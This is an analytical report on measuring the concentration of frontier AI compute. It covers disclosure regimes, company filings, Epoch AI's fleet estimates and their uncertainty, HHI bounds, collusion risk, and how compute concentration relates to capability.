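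Under a separate European rule, the Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023, data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment must report their energy use and other figures each year to a European database. The Commission could in principle use these reports to calculate each operator's share of the power that large European data centres use, but it could not separate AI chips from other servers or tell which developer had rented them. Outsiders cannot calculate even the operators' shares. They get totals by country, because the detailed rules of 2024 require the Commission and national governments to keep figures for individual data centres confidential.

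The American government collects less. In early 2024 its Energy Information Administration began an emergency survey of cryptocurrency miners' electricity use. After a mining company and an industry group sued, the agency dropped the survey and agreed to destroy the answers it had received. In 2026 it started pilot surveys of data centres in Texas, Washington state and northern Virginia. If it extended them nationwide, it could learn how many megawatts each operator uses, but not which companies' models run on the chips.

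### What securities filings reveal

Companies that want to sell shares to the public must disclose much about their finances but less about their equipment. The next table shows how widely measures of Anthropic's compute differ in its 2026 filings. The two figures for the first half of the year and the figure for leases that have not started come from Global Data Center Hub. The commitments to cloud companies come from Sean (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, and the last row comes from EconoTimes (2026), *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*.

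| Figure | Billions of dollars | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Property and equipment, first half of 2026 | 0.48 | Spending on assets that Anthropic bought |
| Compute and infrastructure expense, first half of 2026 | 8.9 | The cost of the compute it used |
| Minimum commitments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft | 276.2 | What it owes three clouds even if it leaves the capacity idle |
| Leases signed but not started by 30 June | 321.4 | Rent for capacity that will arrive later |
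| Purchase and lease obligations, 10 November amendment | 900.9 | Future payments, mostly for computing |

The last figure is almost 1,900 times the first. The categories overlap, so adding them up would count some of the money twice. The $900.9 billion total also covers contracts of very different lengths, some lasting 20 years, and only $70.7 billion of it falls due in the 12 months after September 2026. To estimate how many chips Anthropic could use next year, a reader would still have to guess how much compute a dollar buys under each contract.

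We can calculate Anthropic's dependence on its suppliers directly from the filings. According to Sean, the company must pay Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon at least $110 billion and Microsoft at least $44.9 billion, which gives an HHI of about 3,780. Adding the SpaceX deals at their full $120.5 billion lowers the index to about 2,750. The SpaceX figure is a maximum and the others are minimums, so the true index may be somewhere in between. This supplier index is useful to anyone worried about foreclosure, but it doesn't measure Anthropic's share of the world's compute.

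Analysts cannot calculate each developer's share of compute spending from company filings, because developers do not all file the same figures. Google and Meta report their results by business segment, and neither lists the compute costs of its AI laboratory separately. Even if they did, spending would overstate the share of capacity held by a developer that pays high rents for compute.

### Bills in Congress and voluntary reports

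In early December 2026, Congress had three major proposals on frontier AI, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in Transformer: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. None has become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. These measures focus on models, so they would not by themselves reveal a company's share of compute.

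Some proposed federal bills could bring the government closer to knowing a developer's share of the world's AI compute. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, and the regulator would have good reason to ask about that model's training compute. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they might learn how much capacity each company has. The FRONTIER Act, which sets no binding federal safety standards, seems less likely to produce such figures. Under any of the three, the regulator would also need data on cloud providers and other large users to calculate a developer's share.

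Pilz and colleagues suggest a more direct rule, under which companies would report the performance of their largest AI supercomputers and the full extent of their infrastructure. The government could then calculate the share of compute that each covered company owns. To calculate shares by user, it would also need to know who rents how much compute.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, November 2026) proposes that each AI company log all the compute it uses, recording the chip type, hours, user and kind of work. The company would convert the hours into a common unit such as H100e and add an estimate of idle capacity. It would then publish how it divides its compute, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would verify the report. In a hypothetical example, 64 percent of compute goes to research that makes models more capable, 19 percent goes to serving customers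 and 7 percent sits idle. Dean and Larsen want false reports to carry legal liability, because executives might lie and staff might find convenient ways to classify their work.

Dean and Larsen designed the scheme to verify that companies are slowing down their research, and the published percentages would not reveal market shares. But the private logs would contain the data needed for an index of users. A regulator could add up each company's H100e-hours and divide by the total, without tracing who owns the chips.

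Anthropic has voluntarily published some figures of this kind. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how the company allocates compute, how much of its research AI carries out, and how well people oversee AI agents. Safety work took about 6 percent of its research compute in one week of July 2026, and AI-driven research about 12 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Six percent of a large fleet can exceed 20 percent of a small one, so readers can't use these percentages to compare how much compute two companies devote to an activity unless both also publish their totals.

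### Arguments for secrecy

Security is one reason to keep capacity private. A public map of the largest clusters would help spies and saboteurs choose targets. Companies could avoid most of this risk by publishing totals without locations, but totals also have strategic value. Pilz and colleagues, for example, recommend that governments gather intelligence on other countries' AI compute.

Companies also fear losing a competitive advantage. A developer that discloses alone gives its rivals information and gets none in return, but this is a better argument against voluntary disclosure than against a rule for everyone. Rivals may already know more than the public does, because SemiAnalysis, Omdia and other firms sell data on AI hardware. To the extent that they do, secrecy mostly keeps the figures from researchers and citizens.

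The economic objection is that publishing capacity could make collusion easier. Companies that agree to hold back supply are each tempted to cheat by expanding, and the agreement lasts only if the others notice soon enough to retaliate. In 1993, Denmark's competition authority began publishing the prices that individual concrete producers charged, hoping to encourage competition. Prices rose by 15 to 20 percent within a year. The economists Svend Albæk, Peter Møllgaard and Per Overgaard concluded in 1997 that the published prices had probably helped the producers to coordinate.

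The earlier example of two equal clouds, each with costs of $40 per unit, shows why speed matters. If they compete, each earns $400 a quarter. If they agree to rent out only 15 units each, the price rises to $70 and each earns $450. A cloud that secretly expands to 22.5 units while the other keeps to the agreement earns about $506.

Cheating therefore brings an extra $56 a quarter until the other cloud finds out, and costs $50 a quarter from then on if the two go back to competing. Let δ be the value today of a dollar of profit next quarter, and T the number of quarters before discovery. Cheating does not pay if

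56.25 (1 − δᵀ) ≤ 50 δᵀ

which means that δᵀ must be at least 0.53. Suppose δ is 0.8, a low value that allows for the chance that new technology will upset the market. The agreement then holds if discovery takes one or two quarters, but not if it takes three or more. Quarterly publication of each cloud's capacity could sustain collusion, while annual publication would leave time to profit from cheating.

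### Publishing only the index

A regulator could collect the figures in confidence and publish only the HHI. The U.S. Census Bureau has long published HHIs for manufacturing industries while keeping each company's figures confidential. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends that governments develop a similar system of confidential reporting on how companies use AI in their own research, possibly publishing industry-wide totals. The figures collected would include the distribution of compute.

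However, an index for a small group can reveal the shares behind it. If a market has two companies and an HHI of 6,800, their shares must be 80 and 20 percent. With three companies, each can work out the other two's shares. A company that knows it has 50 percent and sees an index of 3,800 knows that the others' shares add up to 50 and their squares to 1,300, so they must be 30 and 20 percent. With five developers, as in Epoch AI's estimates, a company has too many unknowns to calculate its rivals' shares exactly, but if it has good estimates for some of them, it could still narrow down the rest.

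The regulator could reduce this problem by rounding the index, publishing it once a year, including more companies, and keeping the market total secret so that a company would not know its exact share. These precautions would also address much of the worry about collusion, because a change in the index doesn't show which company expanded.

Such an index would give economists much of what they need to tell whether a market is becoming more concentrated. People worried about who can direct compute at frontier AI would also need the leader ratio and the developers' joint share of the world total. The regulator could publish both, but the ratio would reveal more about individual companies.

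Confidential reporting also requires the public to trust the government with the full figures. In some scenarios for AI-enabled coups, heads of government seize power, and a confidential register would show them where the compute is. Giving access to legislators, courts or several independent auditors would make the figures harder to misuse, though each additional recipient makes a leak more likely.

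## How hidden fleets are estimated and how far the index can move

Most of the company shares in these indices come from Epoch AI, which estimates the fleets from chip sales, electrical power, cloud bills and evidence about individual sites. It publishes its models, so we can see where errors enter and work out how far they could move the index.

### From Nvidia's revenue to owners' fleets

Nvidia doesn't publish a list of who ends up with its chips, so Epoch AI starts from the share of data-centre revenue that Nvidia regularly attributes to its largest customers. In the quarter to July 2025, Nvidia attributed about 50 percent to "large cloud service providers", which Epoch AI takes to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. In the quarter to January 2026, it attributed slightly over 50 percent to "hyperscalers", a group that also includes Meta. The difference between the two groups matters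 because Meta alone accounts for about an eighth of Nvidia's data-centre sales.

Analysts' estimates then help split the total among companies. Bloomberg's analysts put Microsoft at 19 percent of Nvidia's total revenue up to January 2025. Data centres brought in about 88 percent of that revenue, so Microsoft would have had between 21 and 22 percent of the data-centre part, and Epoch AI uses 21. Epoch AI had no comparable analyst figures for 2025, so it kept Microsoft at 21 percent, raised Meta from 11 to about 13 and Amazon and Google to about 9 each, and gave Oracle 7 or 8, to make the sums roughly match Nvidia's statements.

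Capital spending was the reason for raising the estimate of Meta's share. If the share had stayed at 11 percent, Nvidia's chips would have made up a smaller part of Meta's capital spending in 2025 than in 2024, which is hard to believe when AI was causing Meta to spend much more. At 13 or 14 percent, that part rises slightly. However, a rough model based directly on capital spending gives 11 percent for Meta and 18 for Microsoft. The check supports the general size of the shares but is too imprecise to distinguish 11 percent from 13.

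We therefore know the combined share of the largest buyers better than we know how they divide it, and the HHI depends on both. With Oracle at 7.5 percent, the five hyperscalers' shares total 59.5 percent and contribute 828 points to an index of Nvidia's customers. If their shares were equal, they would contribute 708. If Microsoft had 30 percent and the other four split the rest of the 59.5 percent equally, they would contribute about 1,120.

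Large buyers also get more chips for their money. According to SemiAnalysis, hyperscalers pay 5 to 10 percent less for Nvidia servers than neoclouds do. If buyers with half the market get a discount of d and everyone else pays the full price, the favoured buyers get more chips per dollar than the average buyer by a factor of

(1 − d/2)/(1 − d)

With a 10 percent discount the factor is 1.06, so Microsoft's 21 percent of revenue buys about 22 percent of the chips.

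The last step is a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times, each time drawing every uncertain input at random from its plausible range. The median result becomes the estimate, and the 5th and 95th percentiles become the ends of the 90 percent interval. For Google, Epoch AI combines about 1.2 million H100e of Nvidia chips with 3.7 million H100e of TPUs and gets a fleet of between 4.25 and 5.85 million H100e. If everyone else's chips stay at 15 million H100e, the HHI for owners is about 1,165 at the bottom of Google's range and 1,365 at the top, compared with 1,253 using the median figures.

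CoreWeave publishes more than the hyperscalers do, so its fleet is easier to estimate. It reported 250,000 chips and 360 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2024, and 850 megawatts a year later. Epoch AI assumes that CoreWeave bought the same mix of chips as Nvidia's other customers outside China, and calculates that it had 781,000 H100e running and another 71,000 waiting for power. At typical rents, a fleet of that size would have earned about $4.9 billion in 2025, close to CoreWeave's actual revenue of $5.1 billion. Estimates for Microsoft and Google can't be checked this way, because neither company reports its revenue from AI chips separately.

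### OpenAI's compute from its electrical power

OpenAI is the only frontier developer that has published its total capacity over several years. It gave 0.2 gigawatts for the end of 2023, 0.6 for 2024 and 1.9 for 2025. To convert the last figure into H100e, Epoch AI first has to decide whether OpenAI meant IT power or gross power. IT power is the most that the servers, networking and other computing equipment can draw. Gross power also includes cooling and electrical losses, and is 1.1 to 1.7 times as high.

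Epoch AI assigns a 90 percent probability that OpenAI's figure of 1.9 gigawatts refers to IT power, partly because companies in the industry usually quote IT power. If OpenAI meant gross power, it had just over a million H100e, which seems too few. The model also allows for rounding, since 1.9 gigawatts could be anything from 1.85 to 1.95, and for a small error in the figure itself. After these adjustments the median is 1,950 megawatts.

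The next step is to work out which chips used that power. An H100 and its share of the surrounding equipment need about 1,450 watts, so a megawatt supplies about 690 H100e. A Blackwell GB200 needs about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100e, so a megawatt supplies about 1,210. OpenAI hasn't published its mix of chips. Epoch AI assumes that the capacity OpenAI added each year had the same mix as Nvidia's sales, after a delay of half a quarter to two quarters for installation. Assuming a longer delay gives an estimate with fewer Blackwell chips and less compute from the same power.

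| Step, end of 2025 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Starting figure | 1.9 GW, from OpenAI | 1.4 GW, from an OpenAI memo |
| IT power in the model (MW) | 1,950 | 1,377 |
| 90% interval for power (MW) | 1,441–2,291 | 992–1,889 |
| H100e per megawatt | about 890 | 865 |
| Compute (millions of H100e) | 1.74 | 1.19 |
| 90% interval (millions of H100e) | 1.25–2.19 | 0.84–1.72 |

Cloud spending gives a second estimate of OpenAI's compute. The company reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. If spending grew at a steady percentage rate, it was running at about $24 billion a year by the end of 2025. At $1.70 per H100e-hour, that would pay for 1.64 million H100e running around the clock. A fuller version of this calculation by Epoch AI has the same figure as its median, with an interval of 1.14 to 2.41 million.

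The two methods use different evidence, so their agreement is encouraging. They agree less well for the end of 2024, when the spending method gives 506,000 H100e and the power method gives 384,000. Epoch AI prefers the power method because the spending method has to convert a yearly bill into a rate on a particular day, and that conversion depends on how quickly spending grew within the year.

### Anthropic and a competitor's memo

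The main evidence for Anthropic's power capacity at the end of 2025 is a leaked memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI had a reason to understate Anthropic's capacity, and it may also have been mistaken, so Epoch AI uses a wide range of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts.

Anthropic's chips are also more varied. Epoch AI assumes that Amazon's Trainium2 accounted for about half of Anthropic's power, and Nvidia chips and Google's TPUs for the rest. Trainium2 supplies about 750 H100e per megawatt and the others about 980. Raising Trainium2's share of the power from 20 to 80 percent lowers the estimate by only 15 percent, from 1.30 to 1.11 million H100e. An error in the memo's figure for total power would matter more, because the estimate is proportional to it.

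Anthropic's reported cloud bill suggests a fleet smaller than 1.19 million H100e. The bill was $6.8 billion in 2025, 42 percent of OpenAI's, although the memo gives Anthropic 74 percent of OpenAI's power. If spending grew steadily, it would have reached an annual rate of about $10.8 billion by the end of December. At the hourly price of $1.70 per H100e used for OpenAI, that pays for about 720,000 H100e, which is below Epoch AI's interval. Anthropic could have paid for 1.19 million only if its average price was about $1.03 an hour.

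Such a low price is possible because Trainium chips and TPUs are cheaper to rent than Nvidia's. Spending may also have risen sharply late in the year, which would make the December rate higher than this calculation assumes. Still, the comparison is a reason to take the lower half of Anthropic's interval seriously.

Evidence from individual sites suggests otherwise. Epoch AI estimates that the Indiana campus Amazon built for Anthropic held about 700,000 Trainium2 chips, or 470,000 H100e, at the end of 2025. A Mississippi campus with about 200,000 H100e probably serves Anthropic too. With the Nvidia chips and TPUs that Anthropic rents elsewhere, a total of one million H100e is quite plausible.

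Anthropic announced in April 2026 that it was using more than one million Trainium2 chips, which is about 660,000 H100e. Epoch AI's median estimate for December 2025 implies about 820,000 of these chips. The two figures are reasonably consistent, since the announcement came months later, when Amazon was still expanding the Indiana campus.

The spending figures for 2024 and 2025 come from press reports, and Anthropic's prospectus makes it possible to check a later reported figure. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic reportedly planned to spend about $6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026. Forlini reported that the prospectus puts the cost at $5.6 billion, 7 percent less. One close match doesn't prove that the earlier reports were right, but a 7 percent error would hardly affect the index.

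### Satellite images and permits

A large data centre is hard to hide. Epoch AI tracks large AI sites using satellite images, which show when buildings and cooling equipment appear, and permits, which can reveal the planned power supply. The largest site it knows of is the Indiana campus, which has grown to roughly 700,000 H100e, with about 1.1 gigawatts of power and $35 billion in capital costs.

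This evidence is most useful for setting a minimum and for dating an expansion. SpaceX's filings don't show exactly when each part of Colossus 2 started running. Epoch AI estimated from satellite images that the site still had only its first 110,000 chips in January 2026, so its model gives a one-in-three chance that any of the second batch was running at the end of 2025. The satellite evidence and company statements about the number of chips are why SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval of the five developers.

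An image can't show who rents the chips inside a building. At the Mississippi campus, for example, the claim that Anthropic is the tenant comes from at least one industry analyst. The sites that Epoch AI tracks also hold only a minority of the world's AI compute, and a company that spreads its chips over many small buildings will look smaller in such data than one that builds a few huge campuses. Site evidence is therefore better for checking a company's estimated total than for calculating market shares.

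### The laboratories inside Google and Meta

Satellite images and power figures help even less with Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, because the question there is how a parent company divides its own chips. For Google, Epoch AI uses a statement by the chief financial officer that about half of the company's machine-learning compute went to Google Cloud in 2025. Part of that half belongs to DeepMind, because the cloud business also serves Gemini models to companies. The calculation is

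DeepMind's share = (0.50 × 0.35) + (0.50 × 0.57) = 0.46

where 0.35 is DeepMind's estimated share of the cloud half and 0.57 its share of the other half. The first could be as low as 0.20 or as high as 0.61, and the second could lie anywhere between 0.40 and 0.81. Multiplying 0.46 by the 3.42 million H100e that Google was running gives about 1.58 million for DeepMind.

Two other pieces of evidence support a large share. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent about $16.8 billion in 2025 on a cost category that mostly covers shared AI research. SemiAnalysis estimated that training at DeepMind took about 40 percent of Google's compute. The SemiAnalysis estimate is hard to reconcile with the finance chief's statement, because adding the compute that serves Gemini to consumers would leave little for Google's other AI systems.

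For Meta, Epoch AI assumes that the laboratory had between 33 and 80 percent of the running fleet, and calls this range "pretty rough and 'vibe-sy'". Commentators on a podcast had put recommendation systems at 50 to 60 percent of Meta's chips in mid-2025. Meta said only that most of its capital spending that year would go to its core business, which includes things other than AI. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) acknowledges that its ranges involve some guesswork. Simulations can show how that guesswork affects the results, but more runs would not make the ranges more accurate.

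### Bounds when part of a market is unseen

Even perfect estimates for the named companies would leave the residual, the part of the total that a source doesn't assign to anyone. Akimitsu leaves it unsquared, as if countless tiny holders shared it. Any other division gives a higher index, so the result is a lower bound:

HHI ≥ Σ sᵢ²

Here sᵢ is the share of each named holder. The opposite assumption is that one hidden holder has the entire residual, R. This gives an upper bound:

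HHI ≤ Σ sᵢ² + R²

We can do better if we know that no hidden holder is larger than some share c. A hidden holder with a share h then contributes h², which is at most c × h. Adding this up over all the hidden holders gives at most c × R:

HHI ≤ Σ sᵢ² + cR

As shares of the 16 million H100e that Epoch AI uses for the compute running worldwide, the five frontier developers contribute 325 points to the index and leave a residual of 61.7 percent. If no hidden user is larger than SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five at 3.84 percent, the residual adds at most 237 points. The table gives the bounds for this case and two others.

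| Market | Unseen (percent) | Lower bound | Upper bound with a cap | Upper bound, one hidden holder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five developers, within all running compute | 62 | 325 | 563 | 4,133 |
| Owners of AI compute, end of 2025 | 22 | 1,253 | 1,347 | 1,737 |
| Cloud revenue, third quarter of 2026 | 22 | 1,346 | 1,390 | 1,830 |

The developers' bounds are far apart because so much of the compute is unseen. The highest figure, 4,133, would require a single hidden user to have 9.9 million H100e, more than Google and Microsoft owned together. The index for owners stays below the American threshold of 1,800 even if one company holds the whole residual.

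The cap on an unlisted company's share is justified when a source ranks the largest holders. The cloud revenue figures come from such a ranking, so no unlisted company can be much larger than the smallest one listed. Epoch AI's list of owners includes xAI because it builds frontier models, so an unlisted company could own more than xAI. But Epoch AI thinks CoreWeave is probably the largest owner of Nvidia chips after the five hyperscalers. The table therefore uses CoreWeave's 4.3 percent as the cap for owners, rather than xAI's smaller share.

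For the developers, the cap of 3.84 percent is, strictly speaking, too low. By Epoch AI's figures, Meta used about 830,000 H100e outside its AI laboratory, mainly for recommendations, and Google used about 735,000 for internal purposes unrelated to DeepMind. Both exceed SpaceXAI's 615,000. Counting them as separate users at their estimated size raises the upper bound of 563 by only about 10 points, so it is still a reasonable guide. A cap would be much less reliable in a market where a whole country's companies are missing from the data.

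The bounds account for missing holders but not for poor estimates. Akimitsu labels each of his figures as measured, derived from measured data, modeled, or a proxy for something else. By that standard nearly all the developers' shares are modeled, so an index calculated from them is modeled too, even when its bounds are close together.

### Errors that cancel and errors that do not

Some errors change every company's estimate without changing its share. If T is the total number of chips sold and aᵢ is the fraction that company i bought, its fleet is aᵢT and its share is

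aᵢT/(a₁T + a₂T + … + aₙT) = aᵢ/(a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ)

T cancels out of the ratio between Microsoft's and Meta's Nvidia fleets. If Nvidia sold 10 percent fewer chips than Epoch AI thinks, the estimates of both fleets are about 11 percent too high, but the ratio is still right.

Overlapping intervals can be misleading, as Epoch AI warns. If Nvidia sold between 9 and 11 million chips, and one company bought 30 percent of them and another 26 percent, then the first has between 2.7 and 3.3 million and the second between 2.3 and 2.9 million. The intervals overlap, but the first company has more chips in every case because both shares are of the same total.

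Errors only partly cancel when companies use different chips. If Nvidia's total of about 13 million H100e were 10 percent too high, Google's share of the world's compute would be 26 percent instead of 25, because most of its fleet is TPUs. That would add about 50 points to Google's contribution to the HHI.

A longer delay between the sale of chips and their use lowers both the world's running total and the estimates for some developers. A two-quarter delay lowers the world total to about 12 million H100e, which would put the five developers' joint share at 51 percent if their own compute stayed the same. But fewer of Google's and Meta's own chips would also be running, and with the fractions that Epoch AI uses for the longest delays, the median estimate falls to about 1.26 million H100e for DeepMind and about 840,000 for Meta's laboratory. The five developers then have about 5.6 million H100e,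 or 47 percent, so they probably had less than half of the world's running compute even with the longer delay.

An error in allocation moves compute from one company to another and doesn't cancel. If x percentage points of a market really belong to company i and not to company j, correcting the mistake changes the index by

2x(sᵢ − sⱼ + x)

Allocation errors change the index most when they involve companies of very different sizes. Suppose the estimates give two companies 20 percent each, but 5 percentage points of the second company's share belong to the first. Correcting the error adds 50 points to the index. If the estimates had given the first company 30 percent and the second 10, the same correction would add 250.

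### An interval for the five developers

The HHI of 2,219 among the five developers is calculated from median estimates, so it should be reported with an uncertainty interval. Raising the estimates by 10 percent, one at a time, shows which ones most affect the HHI.

| Estimate raised by 10 percent | Change in HHI |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | +40 |
| Google DeepMind | +23 |
| Anthropic | −8 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | −17 |
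| SpaceXAI | −23 |
| All five | 0 |

Raising a large developer's figure makes the group more unequal, and raising a small developer's figure makes it less so. Anthropic is close to the average size, so changes to its figure, and the doubts about the OpenAI memo, have little effect on this index.

We can combine the errors in the five estimates by treating them as independent and assuming that each estimate is as likely to be too high by a given factor as too low by the same factor. With the widths of Epoch AI's intervals, this gives a 90 percent interval for the HHI of very roughly 2,100 to 2,600, equivalent to 3.8 to 4.8 equal developers. The interval extends further above 2,219, the value calculated from the medians, than below it because the HHI for five holders can't be less than 2,000. Random errors also tend to make companies look more unequal, so most of the possible values are above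 2,219.

The assumption that the estimates are independent isn't quite right, because Google's and Meta's share an uncertain delay, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's share uncertainty about what a gigawatt means. Errors that push two estimates in the same direction partly cancel in the index, so allowing for these shared errors would probably make the interval a little narrower.

The same approximation puts the five's combined total at 5.2 to 7.5 million H100e, or 33 to 47 percent of the 16 million running worldwide.

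### Which company leads

Whether OpenAI or DeepMind had more compute at the end of 2025 is much harder to settle. If the errors in the estimates are independent, there is about a 60 percent chance that OpenAI had more. The answer depends mostly on how Google divided its chips.

The HHI is almost no help to anyone worried about a single developer pulling ahead, because it can be similar when different developers lead. If DeepMind has 1.01 million H100e, the bottom of its interval, and the other medians are right, the index is still 2,219, but DeepMind is third and OpenAI has 1.46 times as much compute as the runner-up, Anthropic. If DeepMind has 2.55 million, the top of its interval, the index is about 2,450 and DeepMind has 1.46 times as much compute as OpenAI.

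Other parts of the ranking are more certain. If the errors were independent, there would be about an 8 percent chance that Anthropic had more compute than OpenAI. Epoch AI considers it almost certain that Anthropic had less, which seems reasonable. OpenAI probably used the same definition of power for both companies in its memo, so correcting a mistake about that definition would shrink both estimates and leave OpenAI ahead. OpenAI also raised about 50 percent more money than Anthropic in 2025. SpaceXAI was probably fifth, since the top of its interval is only slightly above the bottom of the interval for Meta's laboratory.

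Some changes in the index are easier to establish than its level. On the median figures, Anthropic's rental of Colossus 1 raises the HHI among the five developers by 128 points. The increase is about 85 points at the bottom of Anthropic's interval and about 175 at the top. We can be confident that the deal by itself increased concentration among the developers, even though the index is uncertain by several hundred points. We can be less confident about the 24-point rise during 2025, because it comes from comparing two sets of uncertain estimates, and the true change could easily have been a fall.

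All these figures also go out of date quickly. The estimates for developers in Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* were last updated on 9 September 2026 but describe December 2025. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with a cloud bill of $6.8 billion for all of 2025. If each company's compute grew as fast as its spending, fourfold for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI, OpenAI's compute lead over Anthropic would shrink from 46 percent to about 10 percent in a year.

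## Whether capability is more concentrated than compute

The HHI of 2,219 measures how concentrated chips are among the five frontier developers. It doesn't measure who can build the most capable models or do the most with them. A developer with twice its rival's compute might build a model that is barely better, or one that does work the rival's model can't. Capability would be less concentrated than compute in the first case and more concentrated in the second.

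### How a lead in compute could grow

A large training run needs its chips under one organisation's control, but a concentration index treats compute as if it could be added together across any number of holders. Suppose a hundred companies own 10,000 H100e each. Together they own a million, and the HHI is 100. A training run that takes three months on 200,000 H100e would take any one of these companies five years. Twenty of them could pool their chips, but slow links between distant sites would leave many of the chips idle.

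Compute also improves later models through research. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between R&D and serving customers in 2025. In 2024, most of its R&D compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. A developer with few chips to spare has to test fewer ideas, or test them on models too small to show whether they will work at full size.

What a developer learns from those experiments can have the same effect as extra chips. If a secret method lets OpenAI get twice as much from each chip as its rivals do, its 1.74 million H100e are equivalent to 3.49 million, and the HHI among the five developers rises from 2,219 to 2,816. If SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five, has the method instead, the HHI falls to 2,082. Proprietary methods therefore concentrate capability only if the developers with the most compute also have the best methods.

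Strong models may speed up their developers' research. Chan and colleagues describe a loop in which AI systems find improvements that lead to better systems, which find more improvements. Many copies of an automated researcher could work in parallel, as long as there is compute to run them. Chan and colleagues add that a shortage of compute for experiments could slow the loop. Suppose research output is proportional to the square root of the product of researchers' effort and experimental compute. If AI quadruples the effort while experimental compute stays fixed, output doubles. For output to quadruple, the developer would also need four times as many chips for experiments. Under this assumption, automation would leave developers depending on compute at least as much as before.

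A developer's rivals can use its models for their own research unless it keeps them to itself. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources to describe this fear inside both companies. Holding back a dangerous model may well be the right decision, but if staff still use it for research, the company's lead could grow without any change in its share of chips.

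### An exponent and a threshold

We can make the disagreement exact by giving each developer a weight equal to its compute raised to a power a. The index for capability is then

HHI(a) = 10,000 × Σ Cᵢ²ᵃ / (Σ Cᵢᵃ)²

where Cᵢ is developer i's compute. With a = 1, capability is exactly as concentrated as compute. A smaller exponent means that extra compute brings diminishing returns, and a larger one means that it brings increasing returns.

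| Exponent a | OpenAI's weight relative to SpaceXAI's | HHI among the five |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2,062 |
| 1 | 2.8 | 2,219 |
| 2 | 8.0 | 2,686 |

These exponents are illustrative, since nobody has measured a true value. Moving from strongly diminishing to strongly increasing returns changes the index by only about 620 points, because the five developers' fleets are fairly similar in size. The change would be much larger if the group included a developer with a hundredth of OpenAI's compute. At a = 2, that developer would have a ten-thousandth of OpenAI's weight.

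Suppose instead that capability depends on a threshold, and the next important model needs a run on a million H100e. By the median estimates for December 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have enough, and Meta's laboratory falls 4,000 short. Treating the three as equal holders gives an HHI of 3,333. However, the 90 percent intervals for Anthropic and Meta extend well above and below a million, so the HHI could be 2,500 if both qualify or 5,000 if neither does.

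The figure of one million is also invented, and it is high. At 40 percent of their rated 16-bit speed, a million H100s would perform about 3 × 10²⁷ operations in 90 days, roughly three times the 9.4 × 10²⁶ that outsiders estimate for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The developer would also have to stop serving customers and running experiments for those three months. At the same speed and over the same period, a run of GPT-6 Astra's estimated size would need about 305,000 H100s. All five developers had that many at the end of 2025, although SpaceXAI would have needed half its fleet. Size thresholds therefore probably distinguish these five from smaller companies better than they distinguish the five from one another.

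### Diminishing returns

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that a compute lead matters less and less. Their meek models are ones whose developers have a small, fixed budget. They start from a scaling law, an equation that fits how a language model's loss falls as its training compute grows. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. In their version

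loss = 1.7 + 1070 × C^(−0.155)

where C is the number of operations in training. No amount of compute takes the loss below 1.7. Because the exponent is so small, doubling the compute removes only about a tenth of the remaining avoidable loss.

The paper then compares a developer who spends $1,000 on every model with one who also starts at $1,000 but multiplies spending by 3.57 each year. Each year, better hardware gives both developers 1.4 times as much computing per dollar, and better algorithms make each operation 2.8 times as useful. The next table shows the avoidable loss (the part above 1.7), calculated from the paper's formula.

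| Year | Big developer's spending on a model | Avoidable loss, fixed budget | Avoidable loss, growing budget | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | $45,000 | 0.450 | 0.249 | 0.201 | 1.8 |
| 10 | $336 million | 0.102 | 0.014 | 0.088 | 7.2 |
| 15 | $195 billion | 0.035 | 0.002 | 0.034 | 19 |

The difference peaks after about 3.3 years and then shrinks, even though the big developer outspends the other by an ever larger factor. Under an older scaling law with an exponent of 0.057, the peak comes after nine or ten years. The convergence could therefore take so long that other factors determine who leads.

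Gundlach and colleagues found mixed evidence for convergence in actual models. The gap between the best models overall and the best ones sold at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had narrowed quickly. But when they compared models by size, as a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap looked constant or growing. They also limit the argument to models that learn to predict a fixed body of human text. Developers now train models heavily by trial and error and on text written by other models, and a developer with more compute can run more trials and generate more text.

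The last column of the table supports the opposite conclusion, because the ratio between the two losses never stops growing. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up whose authors include all three from the earlier paper, shows that the outcome depends on whether the performance measure has a ceiling. If it does, as a test score does at 100 percent, the small developer eventually catches up. If it doesn't, the gap closes only if performance grows more slowly than log log C, which is itself extremely slow. Going from 10²⁰ to 10⁴⁰ operations raises log log C by just 0.69.

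Their main example is a task with many steps. If a model fails at each step with probability ε, and a single failure ruins the task, the longest task it completes half the time has about

n = ln 2 / ε

steps. Suppose a weak model fails at one step in 100 and a strong one at one step in 1,000. They succeed at 99 and 99.9 percent of single steps, but can handle tasks of 69 and 693 steps. Some years later the weak model fails at one step in 1,000 and the strong one at one in 100,000. The gap in single-step success has shrunk from 0.9 percentage points to 0.1, while the ratio between the task lengths has grown from 10 to 100. A customer who checks every step would hardly notice the difference between the later models. A customer who wants to hand over a month of work would notice little else.

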